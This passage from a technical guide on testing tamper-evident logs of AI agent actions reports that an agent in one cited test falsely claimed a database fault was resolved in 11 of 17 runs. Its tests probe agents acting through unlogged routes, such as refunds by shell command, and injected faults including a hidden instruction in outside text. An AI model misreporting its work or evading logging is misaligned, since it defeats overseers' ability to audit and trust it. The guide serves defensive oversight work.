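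An action can also succeed and then be undone. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as resolved, each time after a test write had succeeded before the fault returned. Checks of the final state rejected all 11 reports. The shop can run an equivalent test with a test provider that returns "success" and then reverses the refund. A checker that reads only R5 will pass the claim, while one that also queries the provider's ledger should catch the reversal.

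Tests for omissions should also include a running agent, because the main danger of an omission is that the agent repeats an action. The method in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) starts two continuations from the same point, one with the full context and one with the summary. It then counts the tool calls in each that repeat an earlier call or that the environment blocks. The full-context continuation is the control, because an agent sometimes repeats calls even when nothing is missing from its context. If the agent tries to refund order 1057 again only when it has the summary, the summary is the likely cause.

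### Looking for actions that nobody logged

After each of these tests, the tester compares the log with outside records, such as the payment provider's ledger.

| Test | Expected result | What a different result points to |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund with a shell command instead of the refund tool | The provider refuses it for lack of a key | The agent can reach a key; if the ledger comparison also misses the refund, nobody would notice |
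| Switch off the recorder and request a refund | The harness doesn't send the request | Payments can go ahead without a record |
| Stop the harness during a refund | The log has an intent record without an outcome | The harness writes records only after calls |
| Have the model request three tool calls in one reply | The log contains all three, including any the harness refused | The harness discards requests that it rejects |
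| Add a correctly chained record of a refund that never happened | The ledger has no matching entry | The comparison looks for missing records but not for invented ones |

The test with three tool calls is based on a real fault in SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness that Dai and colleagues ran as released. When the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, the records from 19 of 28 runs were missing calls the model had made, with nothing to indicate a gap.

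Dai and colleagues found the fault because they kept a second log outside the harness, which recorded traffic between the harness and the model, processes started, and files changed. They compared this log with the harness's own to find events that appeared in only one of them. In 84 runs, with every rule fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 inserted alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records.

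Fixing the rules in advance matters because a supplier can otherwise reduce the number of unaltered records flagged by adjusting the checker until the test log passes. In an earlier test, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exceptions that Dai and colleagues had named beforehand, but only 1 after they added exceptions, some of which they wrote after reading the records.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second log. In a test on 115 altered records and their originals, Claude Sonnet 5 noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. A panel of people noticed 37% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals.

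The outside log must also cover the right kinds of events. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) evaluates a system that seals records of agent runs. Verification rejected all three kinds of tampering tested, and the system recorded every expected model call and every expected call through its main tool protocol. But its records were only 65% complete on average, measured against all the kinds of evidence that ten test scenarios called for. The tester should therefore list every kind of action the agent can take and mark those, such as local file reads, that no outside system records.

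### Shah and Kathrotia's 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia tested a scheme that records more than tool calls. Their harness writes a record whenever information moves between the model's context, the saved transcript, long-term memory and the outside environment. The eight kinds of transfer are reading a tool result, assembling the context, compaction, writing to memory, merging memories, acting, rolling back to an earlier state and delegating to another agent.

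Each record gives the previous record's hash, the time, who acted and under what approval. It also has identifiers, hashes and trust labels for the information before and after the transfer, along with the checks that ran and their results. Records of actions and rollbacks also have identifiers for the saved states involved, including the model server's cache of earlier text in processed form.

The design assumes that an attacker can control the text the agent reads, but not the harness or the record store. Shah and Kathrotia exclude an operator who can rewrite the store, so their experiment includes none of the log damage above. They also leave open what happens if an attacker gets the agent to act through a route that isn't logged.

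Half of the 240 runs were clean. The other half contained inserted faults, with 20 runs in each of six families:

- outside text with a hidden instruction and a forged source
- a user's constraint lost in compaction
- a memory that loses its source's limits on how the agent may use it
- an approval that the agent uses again after a rollback
- a rollback that leaves discarded text in the model server's cache
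- a helper agent that breaks its permissions or the rules for untrusted data.

| Records available | Faults found | False alarms on clean runs | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tracing data (OpenTelemetry) | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| All transfers, fixed rules only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| All transfers, with model checks added | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

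The log of tool calls did badly because many of the faults happen between calls. If the user had told the refund agent to ask before every refund, and compaction dropped that instruction, the next entry in the log would be an ordinary refund of 90 dollars, with no sign that it needed approval. The standard tracing data contained no lasting record of approvals, so the checks flagged legitimate actions as unauthorised.

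The records are quick to write and small, averaging 524 bytes. A compaction record took a median of 81.6 microseconds to write, compared with 12.5 to 22.1 for the other seven types, because the harness has to compare identifiers before and after the summary. These times exclude the model call needed to find a constraint that the summary has lost through rewording.

The 98.3% detection rate is too optimistic for someone who wants to check summaries, because it covers all 120 faults and only one family, with 20 faults, concerns compaction. The fixed rules missed 10 faults, all of them constraints lost through paraphrase, so they caught only 10 of the 20 compaction faults. Adding the model check reduced the misses to 2, so the full scheme caught 18 of 20, or 90%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

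Shah and Kathrotia wrote both the faults and the software that looks for them. A log without the fields a fault affects could not reveal that fault, so the experiment is better evidence that those fields are necessary than that the scheme would find unfamiliar faults. Real errors may be subtler, and another harness may have transfers that bypass the recorder. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that nobody has measured how well the constraint check works on real failures and the scheme needs wider testing with live models on production systems.

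### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose a checker catches every error in 300 trials. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence is the p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 300, this gives p = 0.0099, or about 1%. A checker that misses one error in a hundred would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same value of p.

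| Trials without a miss | Miss rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same calculation applies to false alarms, so Shah and Kathrotia's 120 clean runs are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 2.5%. The calculation holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real cases. Making the same edit 300 times tests a hash comparison no better than making it once, because the code does the same thing every time. For log damage, the tester should vary where and how the log is damaged. Large numbers of trials are more useful for checks that rely on a model.

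### How many flags are right

A good detection rate can still leave staff with many false flags. Take 1,000 claims, of which 30 are wrong, and a checker with 90% detection and 2% false alarms:

- It flags 27 of the 30 wrong claims and misses 3.
- It also flags 2% of the 970 correct claims, or about 19.
- Of about 46 flags, 27 are right, which is 58%.

If only 3 of the 1,000 claims were wrong, the same checker would raise about 23 flags, and only 12% of them would be right. Lowering the false alarm rate helps more than catching the last few errors. 93% of the flags would be right if 30 claims were wrong and the false alarm rate were 0.2%.

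A test set with many faults hides this problem because a larger share of the flags are right. Sanayei and colleagues paired each faulty version with a clean one, so half were faulty. SAURON caught 97% of the faulty versions and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones, which means about 98% of its flags were right. If only 3% of claims were wrong, the same rates would make 60% of its flags right. The shop should therefore estimate how many flags will be right using the error rate from its own random samples, not the one in the test set.

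### Questions for a supplier

Products with verifiable agent logs are still uncommon. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven tracing tools in June 2026 and found none with cryptographic protection against later changes to its records.

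A supplier may promise logs that are "complete and tamper-proof". Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call for separate checks of the two parts of this claim. To test for alteration, a buyer needs keys and a checkpoint that another party holds. To test completeness, the buyer needs a record that the agent doesn't write. No evidence can establish that a log is tamper-proof, or that no action bypassed every recorded route. These questions should bring out what the product can do:

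1. **Who writes each record, and how could the agent act without creating one?** The answer should cover shell commands, helper agents and requests that the harness refuses.
2. **Who outside both our companies holds the checkpoints, and how often do they receive them?** If nobody does, the operator can rewrite the log.
3. **Who can use the signing key?** That person can sign a false record, and the signature will still verify.
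4. **Which outside records do you compare the log with, and do you compare in both directions?** A supplier that names only hashes or signatures hasn't addressed completeness.
5. **What does each record leave out?** Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend stating whether the observation finished, what it covered, and what it excluded and why.
6. **Can we read the summary the agent used and trace each claim to its records?** An encrypted summary rules this out.
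7. **Has anyone independent verified an exported log without your software?** Seyedkazemi Ardebili designed NovaFabric for this, but says no independent party has tried it yet.
8. **What were the detection and false alarm rates for each type of fault, in how many trials, and who chose the faults?** An overall percentage isn't enough. The supplier should also let the buyer damage a copy of the log and run the check.
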